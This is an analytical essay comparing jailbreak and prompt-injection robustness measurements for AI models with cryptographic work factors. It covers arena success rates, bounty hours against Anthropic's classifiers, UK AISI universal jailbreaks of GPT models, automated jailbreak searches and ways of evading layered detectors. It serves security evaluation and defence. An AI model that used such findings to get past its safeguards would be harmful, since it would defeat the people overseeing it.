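| Model | Arena attacks, success within 15 attempts | OpenAI's own tests, average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol is the most robust of the three in the arena benchmark but the least robust in OpenAI's tests. Both results can be correct, since the attacks differ and a model can fail more often on average but in fewer scenarios. The ranking of Claude models also depends on the test. Arena attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5, but Shade broke Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and Sonnet 5 in only seven.

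A ranking of models by their resistance to hidden instructions is also a poor guide to how well they resist their own users. On the arena benchmark, which tests hidden instructions, an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against Sol as against Opus 5. But FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by the cost of a reliable jailbreak, puts Sol in the top group with Claude Fable 5.

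Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons, since it proposed the 2026 contest and its models came out best, but the false names and the programmed checks on the agents' actions make favoritism difficult. In the later benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while its competitors' models may have had some, so any bias from this difference would have been against Claude. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and Sol is probably real for attacks of this kind. The gap between Opus 5 (2.0%) and Mythos 5 (2.6%) is weak evidence of a real difference.

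The best model in a reliable ranking may still not be safe enough to use. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, welcomes the improvement but maintains that prompt injection can't be prevented in the general case. An attacker can send the same hidden instructions to many people's agents at once. At Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an attacker who tried attacks like those in the benchmark on 1,000 agents would expect to take over two of them.

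## Can hours to the first jailbreak be read as a work factor?

Participants in an arena divide their effort among many models, and organizers rarely publish how long participants worked. Some companies and government testers instead attack one named safeguard and record the hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Those hours are the closest thing in machine learning to a stated work factor.

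Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, wants defenders to aim for a work factor. He has published a proof that for any finite set of safeguards, some prompt gets past them all. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), his goal is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". The proof doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find. An attacker can always break AES by trying every key, but the search would take too long to be practical.

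### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters around a chatbot. In the first version, one filter checks the user's request, another checks the reply as the chatbot generates it, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic trains the filters on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed bounty on an early version of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and told them how the system was built. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions could earn up to $15,000.

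The participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One had appeared to, but Anthropic didn't count it because it depended on an error in how the company had installed the filter, even though a real attacker would have used that error.

This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the 4,720 hours are evidence about a filter too restrictive to sell. Anthropic also built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks rather than a new bounty.

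In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the filter online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. After five days, one participant got through all eight questions. Three others followed, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. The two tests took a similar number of hours but had opposite results. The questions, participants and filter version all differed, so nobody can say which mattered most.

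Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report bounties on four later systems, each with eight questions:

1. The "last-generation" system still used separate filters for requests and replies. Participants found four universal jailbreaks, which took them 27 hours on average by their own account.
2. The next system used a single filter that reads each reply together with the request. Participants found one universal jailbreak, after 100 hours.
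3. The third used a cheap filter to screen all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts.
4. The fourth, meant for everyday use, screens traffic with a simple calculation on the chatbot's own internal values. In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, participants found no universal jailbreak. One person found a partial one, which answered more than five of the eight questions, after 30 hours.

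The fourth system refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its clean record doesn't come from blocking nearly half of what people ask. But a clean record guarantees little. The third system also had one, yet according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. The fourth system's record rests on about a third as many attempts as the third's.

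### The UK AI Security Institute's expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards on leading companies' AI systems before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

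The time to a first jailbreak depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, the head of the institute's red team, gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies defend biological topics most heavily, so the most publicized figure is likely to be a model's longest.

The newest results concern hacking. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of the institute's testing, often within hours. The testers had help that no outside attacker would get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that checks replies,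 and the filters' verdicts in real time.

### OpenAI's bounties and outside testing

OpenAI has run bounties on biological misuse since July 2025. The first, described in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent and asked for a single prompt that would get answers to all ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for such a prompt and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and put all findings under a nondisclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private program and raised the top reward to $50,000.

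OpenAI has apparently published no results from any of these. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed the old one, as one would expect under Schechter's scheme, or simply because it wanted more applicants. At $250 an hour, $50,000 pays for 200 hours of expert time, so a reward that stayed unclaimed for a long time would be of some interest if outsiders knew how many people had tried for it.

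The system card for GPT-5.6 gives more detail about private testing. Four outside organizations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour. The best jailbreak from these searches at first let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, but none after OpenAI's changes.

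| Target | Access | Attackers | Hours | Result | Changed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, closed bounty | chat, design explained | about 183 | 4,720 in total | no universal jailbreak | yes |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public demonstration | chat | 339 | 3,700 in total | one universal jailbreak | yes |
| Last-generation classifiers | chat | bounty participants | 27 on average for each finder | four universal jailbreaks | yes |
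| Single combined filter | chat | bounty participants | 100 for the finder | one universal jailbreak | yes |
| Two-stage filter | chat | bounty participants, then outside experts | not published | none in the bounty, some by the experts | yes |
| Classifiers for everyday use | chat | bounty participants | 1,736 in total | no universal jailbreak | not stated |
| Unnamed system, biological misuse | not stated | AISI experts | 10 minutes | universal jailbreak | not stated |
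| Unnamed system six months later | not stated | AISI experts | over 7 | universal jailbreak | not stated |
| GPT-5.5, hacking | not stated | AISI experts | 6 | universal jailbreak | yes |
| GPT-5.6, hacking | partial inside view | AISI experts | often "within hours" | universal jailbreaks in every round | yes |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | chat | vetted applicants | not published | not published | models replaced |

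### Whose hours?

Some of the hours in the table are totals for everyone who took part, and others are the time spent by the person who succeeded. For Anthropic's latest system, the one partial jailbreak took its finder 30 hours, while the participants together worked 1,736. An attacker as good as the finder might need 30 hours, but one picked at random from the group should expect to need far more, because most participants found nothing. This expected effort is the C/p of Schechter's market, the cost of a search divided by its chance of success. An average such as 27 hours leaves out p because it covers only the people who succeeded.

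Cunningham and colleagues also count the time to the fastest break in the latest system's favor, since it was longer than for any earlier system. But participants found only one break in the latest system, compared with 13 in the last-generation system. If they had found 13 in the latest system too, the fastest would probably have taken less time than that single break did.

The attacker's skill matters at least as much. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. That is reassuring about novices working alone, but a novice may be able to get the attack from an expert.

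In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, expert hours are no longer the right unit for the work factor, which depends instead on computing time and on how many attempts the company allows before it closes the account.

The nonprofit FAR.AI already states its results in dollars. It ran 1,500 automated attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, "which puts the cost of finding one above $14,200".

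That last step, the work-factor reading, doesn't follow. The $58 is a sound upper limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak, because somebody found one at that price. The $14,200 is only the amount spent on one kind of search that failed. The UK institute's experts broke GPT-5.6's safeguards against hacking, often within hours, and even 40 hours at $250 an hour costs $10,000, less than the failed search. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the institute had inside information and OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI published. Still, the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

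### Finding a break and reusing it

Even if measured perfectly, the hours to the first jailbreak would reflect the research needed to discover an attack, whereas a cipher's work factor is the computation needed to carry out the attack on each key. SIKE's underlying method survived for eleven years before Castryck and Decru published their attack, which took about an hour per key on the smallest version. The work factor for that version comes from the hour of computation, since the eleven years reflect only how long it took to discover the attack.

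Hours to the first jailbreak correspond to the eleven years. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable recipe. Seven hours of expert time cost $1,750 at $250 an hour. If 1,000 people then use the jailbreak, the cost is $1.75 per person, and they need no skill beyond copying text.

In the institute's best-known comparison, its expert broke the first system in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, and spent seven hours developing a new attack on the second. The factor of 40 is therefore largely the difference between reusing a break and finding one. If somebody published the seven-hour jailbreak and the company did nothing, the second system would also be broken in minutes.

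The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scheme that rates how easy a jailbreak is to discover separately from how easy it is to deploy. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that both are scored from zero to three, and that two further scores cover how much an attacker gains and how widely the jailbreak applies.

Reusing a jailbreak can leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on a set of hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. But defenders can't rely on this loss. On OpenAI's hacking tasks, with blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% under the best automated jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

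Companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks because without one, an attacker has to find a new jailbreak for each request. OpenAI argues that if every step of a hacking operation needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially. That holds only if one failure ruins all the earlier steps. Suppose an operation has ten steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who must start over after any failure completes about one run in 165. One who can retry the failed step needs about 17 attempts in all, on average. Closing accounts after suspicious requests can push an attacker toward having to start over, so the effort required depends on how the company responds to failed attempts as well as on the filter.

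### What a patch does to the record

Companies can repair a safeguard in days, which is an advantage over a cipher built into millions of devices. But after a repair, the hours recorded earlier describe a system that no longer exists. OpenAI describes its 2025 work with the institute as a cycle in which the testers probed a prototype, the company strengthened it, and the testers probed it again.

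After GPT-5.5 was jailbroken in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. A configuration problem kept the institute from confirming how well the final version held up, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version, and there is no figure for the released one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. A month after launch, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with the same safeguards, while some of its products kept the July versions. Some of the earlier evidence presumably applies to the new versions, but nobody has published a way to estimate how much.

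A series of repairs could produce better evidence than a single test if the testers published the time to the first jailbreak in each round. If that time rose from two hours to ten and then to fifty, it would suggest that the repairs were using up the easy jailbreaks. If it stayed at about six hours, easy jailbreaks would look plentiful, and fixing them individually would add little security. Neither OpenAI nor the institute has published these times for GPT-5.6. "Often within hours" in all rounds sounds more like the second pattern, but the description is too loose to rule out improvement in the safeguards.

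### Are rising hours still progress?

Seven hours is still better than ten minutes. The system that lasted seven hours withstood the public attacks and forced an expert to invent something, whereas anyone could have looked up the attack that broke the other in ten minutes. Attackers also get better over time, so a system that takes longer to break a year later has probably improved by more than the increase in hours indicates. The increase here is a factor of about 40, which cryptographers would call a little over five bits. That is tiny for a cipher, but it may be enough to deter someone who would otherwise have copied a prompt from a website.

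The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and it credits the gain in resistance to the effort companies put into defenses. If that is right, companies that put more work into safeguards can expect their models to become somewhat harder to jailbreak.

The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it involves only two systems, possibly from different companies, which the institute chose as an example of progress. Anthropic's series is better controlled, since one company ran all four bounties and graded them in much the same way. Participants found 13 serious breaks (those that answered more than five of the eight questions) in 695,000 attempts on the last-generation system, and eight in 993,000 attempts on the three newer ones. If attempts were independent, a gap that large in the newer systems' favor would arise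 by chance about one time in 20. The latest system had one serious break in 198,000 attempts, but this doesn't show that it is better than the one before, because one would expect only 1.7 breaks at the earlier system's rate. The rewards and questions also changed partway through the series.

The newest expert times don't extend the trend, but they aren't directly comparable. The seven hours in 2025 were for biology, while the six hours for GPT-5.5 and "within hours" for GPT-5.6 were for hacking, and the last group of testers could see inside the safeguards. Learning whether the hours are still rising would require the same team to attack each new model with the same questions, access and standard of success.

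Even a temporary delay has some value. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", time for society to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The length of that buffer depends on how long a jailbreak stays private, how quickly the company fixes it, and how soon a poorly defended model catches up. According to outside data the institute cites, models that anyone can download are only four to eight months behind the leading ones.

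## Why does the same amount of attack prove less about a learned model?

The Twofish team spent over 1,000 hours attacking its own cipher, and participants in Anthropic's latest bounty spent 1,736 hours attacking its filter. The Twofish hours still count toward confidence in the cipher, but the bounty hours will count for little once Anthropic replaces the filter. Six differences between ciphers and learned models explain most of this gap. Better procedures could remove some of these differences, but others follow from what people want a model to do.

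### The target keeps changing

Evidence about a cipher accumulates because the cipher stays the same. Bernstein organized CAESAR, a 59-month competition for ciphers that also detect tampering. In January 2024, he reported that nothing had publicly gone wrong with the winners in the 59 months since it ended. By contrast, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 after about two months.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacking and defending language models is making no progress, partly because companies often update their models without announcing it. If an attack that worked in March fails in May, an outsider can't tell whether the model changed, a filter changed or the attack was unreliable all along.

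The obvious remedy is to keep the system under attack unchanged. Madry's group did this for its image classifiers by publishing a fingerprint of the weights, and anyone can do it with a language model whose weights are available to download. A company could also keep a retired version online for people to attack, but the results would apply to the current version only if the two were similar. Keeping one filter unchanged while the models behind it change would be more useful. Even then, a more capable model might understand a disguised request that its predecessor could not, so some of the earlier evidence about the filter would no longer apply with each new model.

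### Finding a dial

Cryptanalysts can weaken a cipher in steps by cutting rounds or shortening the key. They can then make measurable progress without breaking the full cipher, and sometimes they can extrapolate how much effort a full break would take. For this to work, attacks must succeed on the weaker versions, and the effort they require must rise in a regular way as rounds are added or the key gets longer.

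For an image classifier, the natural setting to vary is the size of the permitted change. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019) advises researchers to plot accuracy against the size of the change and to check that accuracy reaches zero when there is no limit. This exposes faulty attacks, but the curve shows the share of pictures that an attacker can alter successfully and does not measure the work each one takes. An attack with a fixed number of steps takes as long at a limit of 4 as at a limit of 8.

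Researchers can directly measure how much work an attack takes. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) gives figures for an attack that uses only a classifier's outputs and tries to make it choose the least likely label. The attack needed about 118,000 queries on average for a handwritten digit and 60,000 for a small photograph, or roughly 2^17 and 2^16. The easiest photograph took 9,728 queries, while the attack had still failed on another after 256,000. An attack that used the weights needed an average of 82 steps per photograph, and fewer than four for the 20 easiest. These figures measure only the work of particular attacks, and the averages hide the easy pictures that an attacker would choose.

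For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues mention two artificial limits that researchers could adjust. Attackers might be allowed to add only a prefix of fixed length, or to make only a certain number of changes to a sentence. Researchers could then measure how quickly jailbreaks become easier as they relax the limit. According to the paper, the field has largely avoided such limits because researchers prefer to study unrestricted attackers.

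One experiment on safeguards did vary something like the number of rounds. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, describes it in a 2025 interview with Carlini. Researchers put detectors inside a language model to detect when it was writing SQL, the database query language, and then tried to get SQL out of it undetected. They succeeded with almost no loss of quality when the detector was at one layer of the network. When every layer had a detector, they could still avoid detection, but the SQL was poor.

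Carlini compares such stacked detectors to the layers of a block cipher, where an attacker can get past a few but not all of them. If ten detectors each caught 90% of attempts independently, one attempt in ten billion would get through, which is about 33 bits of security. But a trick that fools one detector may well fool the others, and Carlini concedes that a fundamentally different attack might bypass them all. Evans cites a 2017 paper by Warren He and colleagues, "Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong". Another difference is that the SQL experiment measured the damage to the model's output, whereas a reduced-round study measures the attacker's work. Repeating the experiment with one, two, four and eight detectors, and recording the computation each attack needed, would show whether attacks get steadily harder as detectors are added.

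### When does a defense count as broken?

Carlini adapted a comparison from Evans that gives the attacker's chance of success in three fields:

| Field | Chance that defenders aim for | Chance at which the defense counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Systems security | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

An attack that removes one bit of a 128-bit cipher's security is still far from causing harm. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini guesses that a nation could perform about 2^80 operations if it really tried. An attack that takes 2^127 operations would have to become 2^47, or about 140 trillion, times faster before a nation could use it. A classifier that resists half of all attacks has no such margin, and attackers can already fool it at will by the time anyone calls it broken.

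Carlini also says that a 2^127 attack on AES would frighten people and probably make them start thinking about a replacement. He overstates how strict cryptographers are, since nobody replaced AES after the biclique attack of 2011. Still, cryptographers thought the attack worth publishing and debating, even though it saved less than two bits.

Machine learning researchers could adopt this habit by recording small losses, and some already do. RobustBench lists losses of a hundredth of a percentage point, and Anthropic counts jailbreaks that get answers to more than five of its eight questions. But a small loss is a warning only if it contradicts a claim the developer has made. According to Willison (2026), a jailbreak of Claude Mythos prompted a US government response, and Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially "narrow, non-universal" and continued to say that nobody had found a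 universal one. Both statements can be true, but if Anthropic had also stated the minimum effort needed to find a narrow jailbreak, outsiders could have checked whether this one took less.

### Who gets credit for an attack?

Designers of image classifiers have had much less reason than the AES teams to attack each other's work. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty recent papers that used much the same rules, and counted 18 defenses whose robustness later work had shown to be overstated. All 18 corrections came from three papers, each with Carlini and David Wagner among the authors. When so few people do so much of the attacking, a defense may remain unbroken because they haven't reached it yet.

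Bernstein doubts that the incentives in cryptography are healthy either. Academics earn their living by publishing papers, and a steady supply of broken ciphers gives them something to write about. He expects that researchers would oppose a competition that required twice as many rounds as a cipher seems to need, because it would make papers harder to publish. This is a serious criticism of how cryptographers choose security margins, but it weakens the evidence from failed attacks much less, since people who benefit from breaking ciphers have good reason to keep trying.

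A leaderboard could award points for attacks, as the WhibOx contests did, or require each team that submits a defense to attack two others. Arenas already pay attackers, but paying per break draws them to the weakest models. Cryptographers may also be willing to help. Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025) discusses applying differential cryptanalysis to language models and links to a paper from CRYPTO 2020, a leading cryptography conference, on using cryptanalysis to extract neural networks.

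### Patching and withdrawal

Cryptographers usually withdraw a design after a serious break. The European project eSTREAM selected eight stream ciphers in 2008, including F-FCSR. Cryptanalysts then found an efficient way to break F-FCSR using 13 megabytes of its output, and eSTREAM removed it five months after selecting it.

Getting a broken design out of use takes much longer. Researchers publicly broke MD5 in 2004, yet Bernstein notes that the Flame malware was exploiting the weakness by 2010, and the public learned of this only in 2012. A company that repairs its chatbot within days protects its users much better.

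Earlier evidence can still apply after a system is repaired. Attacks on Keccak remained informative after its designers added rounds, because an attack on 16 rounds of the old version was also an attack on 16 rounds of the new one. Results against a filter don't carry over in the same way when it is retrained, because the new filter may stop the reported jailbreak but admit another that the old one would have caught.

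Companies could give each repaired version of a model its own number, rerun all earlier attacks on it, and restart the count of hours spent on new attacks. The reruns would show whether old weaknesses had returned, but only new attacks could reveal new weaknesses. If repairs were frequent, each version would have undergone few hours of new attacks.

### Arguments against whole classes of attack

AES has proofs only against particular kinds of attack. Carlini tells The Cognitive Revolution that cryptographers developed it by finding attacks, fixing what they exploited and repeating this for about 20 years. He thinks machine learning might become secure in the same way, since the method has worked "at least once" in cryptography. But he expects it to be harder, because a model must be useful first and resist attack second, whereas a cipher only has to resist attack. Ciphers must also be fast,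 as Serpent's loss to Rijndael showed, but speed is much easier to specify than usefulness.

Repeated repair works best when each repair comes with a reason why a whole class of attack will now fail. Designers of image classifiers can prove this only for small changes to an image. For language models, Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defenses as long as nobody can formally define a harmful answer or limit what an attacker may type. Developers mostly train models on known attacks, add filters or randomly alter the input. Formal work has so far tended to show what defenses can't do. *Can Your LLM Keep a Secret?* (Fairoze, Garg and Lu, 2026) treats hiding a secret in a model's instructions as a cryptographic game between a defender and an attacker, and reports fundamental limitations of existing defenses.

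A developer can make a stronger argument for a smaller claim. Carlini gives the example of an agent that browses the web inside an ordinary program. If the program blocks all typing into password fields, no prompt can change that, including prompts nobody has thought of, because the program doesn't take instructions from the model. The guarantee is narrow, since a website could still get around it by building a password box without the usual label. But an engineer can check it by reading the program, without relying on hours of failed attacks.

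### Where machine learning has the advantage

An hour spent attacking an image classifier can also reveal more than an hour spent on a cipher. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says he can find out within two days whether a new defense for image classifiers works. His example is a defense published at a leading security conference. Its designers' own attack raised accuracy from 92% to 100% on a sample of pictures, although an attack should lower it. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

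Carlini can work this quickly because gradient descent finds a classifier's mistakes automatically, which it can't do for bugs in ordinary software. He can also run the attack in full, which nobody can do with the attack on seven-round AES. But he says he doesn't think anyone in the world knows how to evaluate a defense for a language model in the same way.

Arena organizers also log failed attempts, which cryptanalysts seldom publish. Adversarial training has held up well, and in 2019 Carlini's slides listed it as the only effective class of defense. Outside attackers have reduced the accuracy of Madry's two 2017 networks by only about two percentage points since the organizers' first strong attacks. Many post-quantum schemes did far worse over a similar period. The published accuracy is therefore probably nearly right, but unlike a work factor, it doesn't measure how much computation an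 attack would need.

### Rules that favor the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues think the problem begins with the usual rules for attacking classifiers, which give the attacker a random picture and allow only slight changes to it. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found none. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone who wants to stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video, because the viewers won't mind.

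Nobody had broken Madry's MNIST network within its rules when it was tested against a wider range of attacks. Its accuracy fell to 0% when attackers could change the background in any way that left the digit readable. Drawing a random line across the picture also worked, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the network.

An attacker may not need to alter the pictures. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The classifier now ranked most robust on RobustBench misclassifies about one picture in 16, and the undefended classifier in the same table about one in 19, so the top-ranked classifier is slightly more vulnerable to this attack.

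Cryptographers also use unrealistic rules, but theirs usually favor the attacker. No real attacker will get 2^88 chosen blocks decrypted, so a cipher that survives under these rules is likely to be safe from the same kind of attack in practice. The standard rules for classifiers let attackers have the weights but forbid moves that any real attacker could make, so surviving under them is much weaker evidence of practical safety.

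Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of it. He thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat them. He also thought researchers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to the conditions they expect. In one comparison, a robust classifier was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Robust accuracy can therefore help people choose between classifiers even without a work factor.

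### Is cryptography the right model?

In 2019 Carlini asked whether research on adversarial examples was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, and concluded that it was closer to cryptography before Shannon. One reason he gave was the difference in success rates. The other was apparently that the standard measure of distortion doesn't match what people see, which would mean the field lacked even a sound definition of its problem.

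Rando, Carlini and colleagues think the move to language models has made defenses even harder to evaluate. With images, researchers at least agreed on what counted as success, but with chatbots they often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defense that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses.

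The group also considers the reply that newer models are harder to attack. It accepts that this may be true on average but says worst-case security has barely improved. Later evidence largely supports this view. Arena success rates are low for the best models, but the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Another reply is that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to real ones. The group sees value in demonstrating real dangers but argues that scientific progress requires smaller, exactly defined problems. That is a good argument for building a dial, even if no real attacker would stay within its limits.

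*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) proposes borrowing from a different field, systems security, whose engineers already deal with huge programs that are hard to interpret and bugs that appear only sometimes. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) repeats a remark from 2016 that supports this approach. Cryptographers can define and analyze an algorithm precisely, he says, but vulnerabilities enter through the software, hardware, networks and users around it. A deployed chatbot is more like those surroundings than like the algorithm.

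Carlini said on The Cognitive Revolution that his median forecast is for models to remain roughly as vulnerable as they are now. He expects engineers to limit the damage, much as companies do by requiring a second person to review code changes. Rando and colleagues agree that layers of protection help users, but warn that complicated and secret defenses prevent rigorous evaluation.

Systems security is the better guide for people who have to deploy a model today. But a company that says a jailbreak costs at least a certain amount is making the kind of claim that cryptographers make about ciphers, and the six conditions are a fair test of it:

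| Process | Does the target stay fixed? | Dial | What counts as a break | What attackers gain | What follows a break | Arguments against classes of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES and SHA-3 competitions | yes, apart from small changes between rounds | rounds, key length or capacity | any attack cheaper than the designers' claim | publications, and an advantage over rivals | NIST usually drops the candidate | yes, for both winners |
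| NIST's post-quantum process | yes, apart from changes between rounds | size of parameters | any attack cheaper than the designers' claim | publications, and an advantage over rivals | withdrawal, or larger parameters | partial, from proofs that assume a hard problem |
| RSA numbers | yes | size of the number | complete factorization | a record, and money until 2007 | users move to longer keys | none |
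| WhibOx contests | yes | none | recovery of the key | points | the program stops earning points | none required |
| Madry's challenges | yes, with a published fingerprint | size of the change, but only at one setting | any fall in accuracy | a place on the leaderboard | the network stays, with a lower score | none |
| RobustBench | yes | size of the change, at a few settings | any fall in accuracy | little credit | the entry stays, with a lower score | proofs for a few entries and small changes |
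| Jailbreak arenas | for a few weeks | none | one harmful action | money for each break | developers use the attacks to improve later models | none |
| Timed tests of safeguards | usually only until the next repair | none | usually a universal jailbreak | a bounty or a salary | the company repairs the safeguard, often under the same name | none |

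## How much attack is enough?

Suppose a company stops changing its safeguard, invites skilled people to attack it and records every hour they spend. After 3,000 hours, nobody has found a universal jailbreak. The company wants to tell its customers the minimum effort needed to find one. It can calculate a minimum using simple statistics, but the figure will be small.

### What survival alone can show

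If breaks arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour of attack, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to about 5% when λT = 3. So if attackers find nothing in T hours, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T. This is the hourly version of the 3/n limit for arena attempts.

With 3,000 clean hours, the upper limit on the break rate is one per 1,000 hours. At $250 an hour, a break would cost attackers like the ones who tried an average of at least $250,000. Supporting a claim this way takes three times as many clean hours as the claimed average per break. To claim an average of at least a million hours, the company would need three million clean hours, which would take 1,500 people a year and cost $750 million.

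Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied the same problem for aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. They calculated the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t. If one starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely, the chance is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. After 3,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 27,000 is only 10%.

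By this formula, after 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's closed bounty, the system had a 56% chance of surviving the roughly 3,700 hours of the public demonstration. It was therefore unsurprising that one participant found a universal jailbreak during the demonstration. This isn't a proper test of the formula, because the filter and the questions had changed in between.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that treating all failure rates as equally likely is unrealistic, so they also tried other starting beliefs. In one of their examples, someone who concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million more must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test began. The test raised it by about four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the system works.

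### Measuring effort

A system can stay unbroken forever if nobody attacks it. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, therefore proposed measuring security by the attacker's effort instead of time. Their basic measure is R(e) = P(E > e), the probability that the system survives an effort of e, where E is the effort needed for the next break.

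It is difficult to decide what to count as attack effort. One proposal includes money, elapsed time, skill and experience, including time spent practicing on a different system, and even the size of a bribe. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* adds education, computer time and time online. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on how to measure the effort that attackers spend and the reward they get. A cipher's work factor also measures effort, but it counts only operations, which take about the same effort whoever performs them. The value of an hour spent attacking a chatbot depends heavily on who the attacker is.

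Years are an even worse measure of attack effort than hours. Keccak's designers publish small versions of it as challenges. One with six rounds and an 800-bit state had been open for fifteen years when *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, November 2026) reported a collision for it. The paper puts the cost of the AI models for this and twelve other results at under $1,000, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. That cost is self-reported, but anyone can check the collision by hashing the two messages. The collision doesn't threaten SHA-3, which applies 24 rounds to a state twice as large, but it suggests that people had spent little of those fifteen years on the challenge.

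### Why no count reaches 2^128

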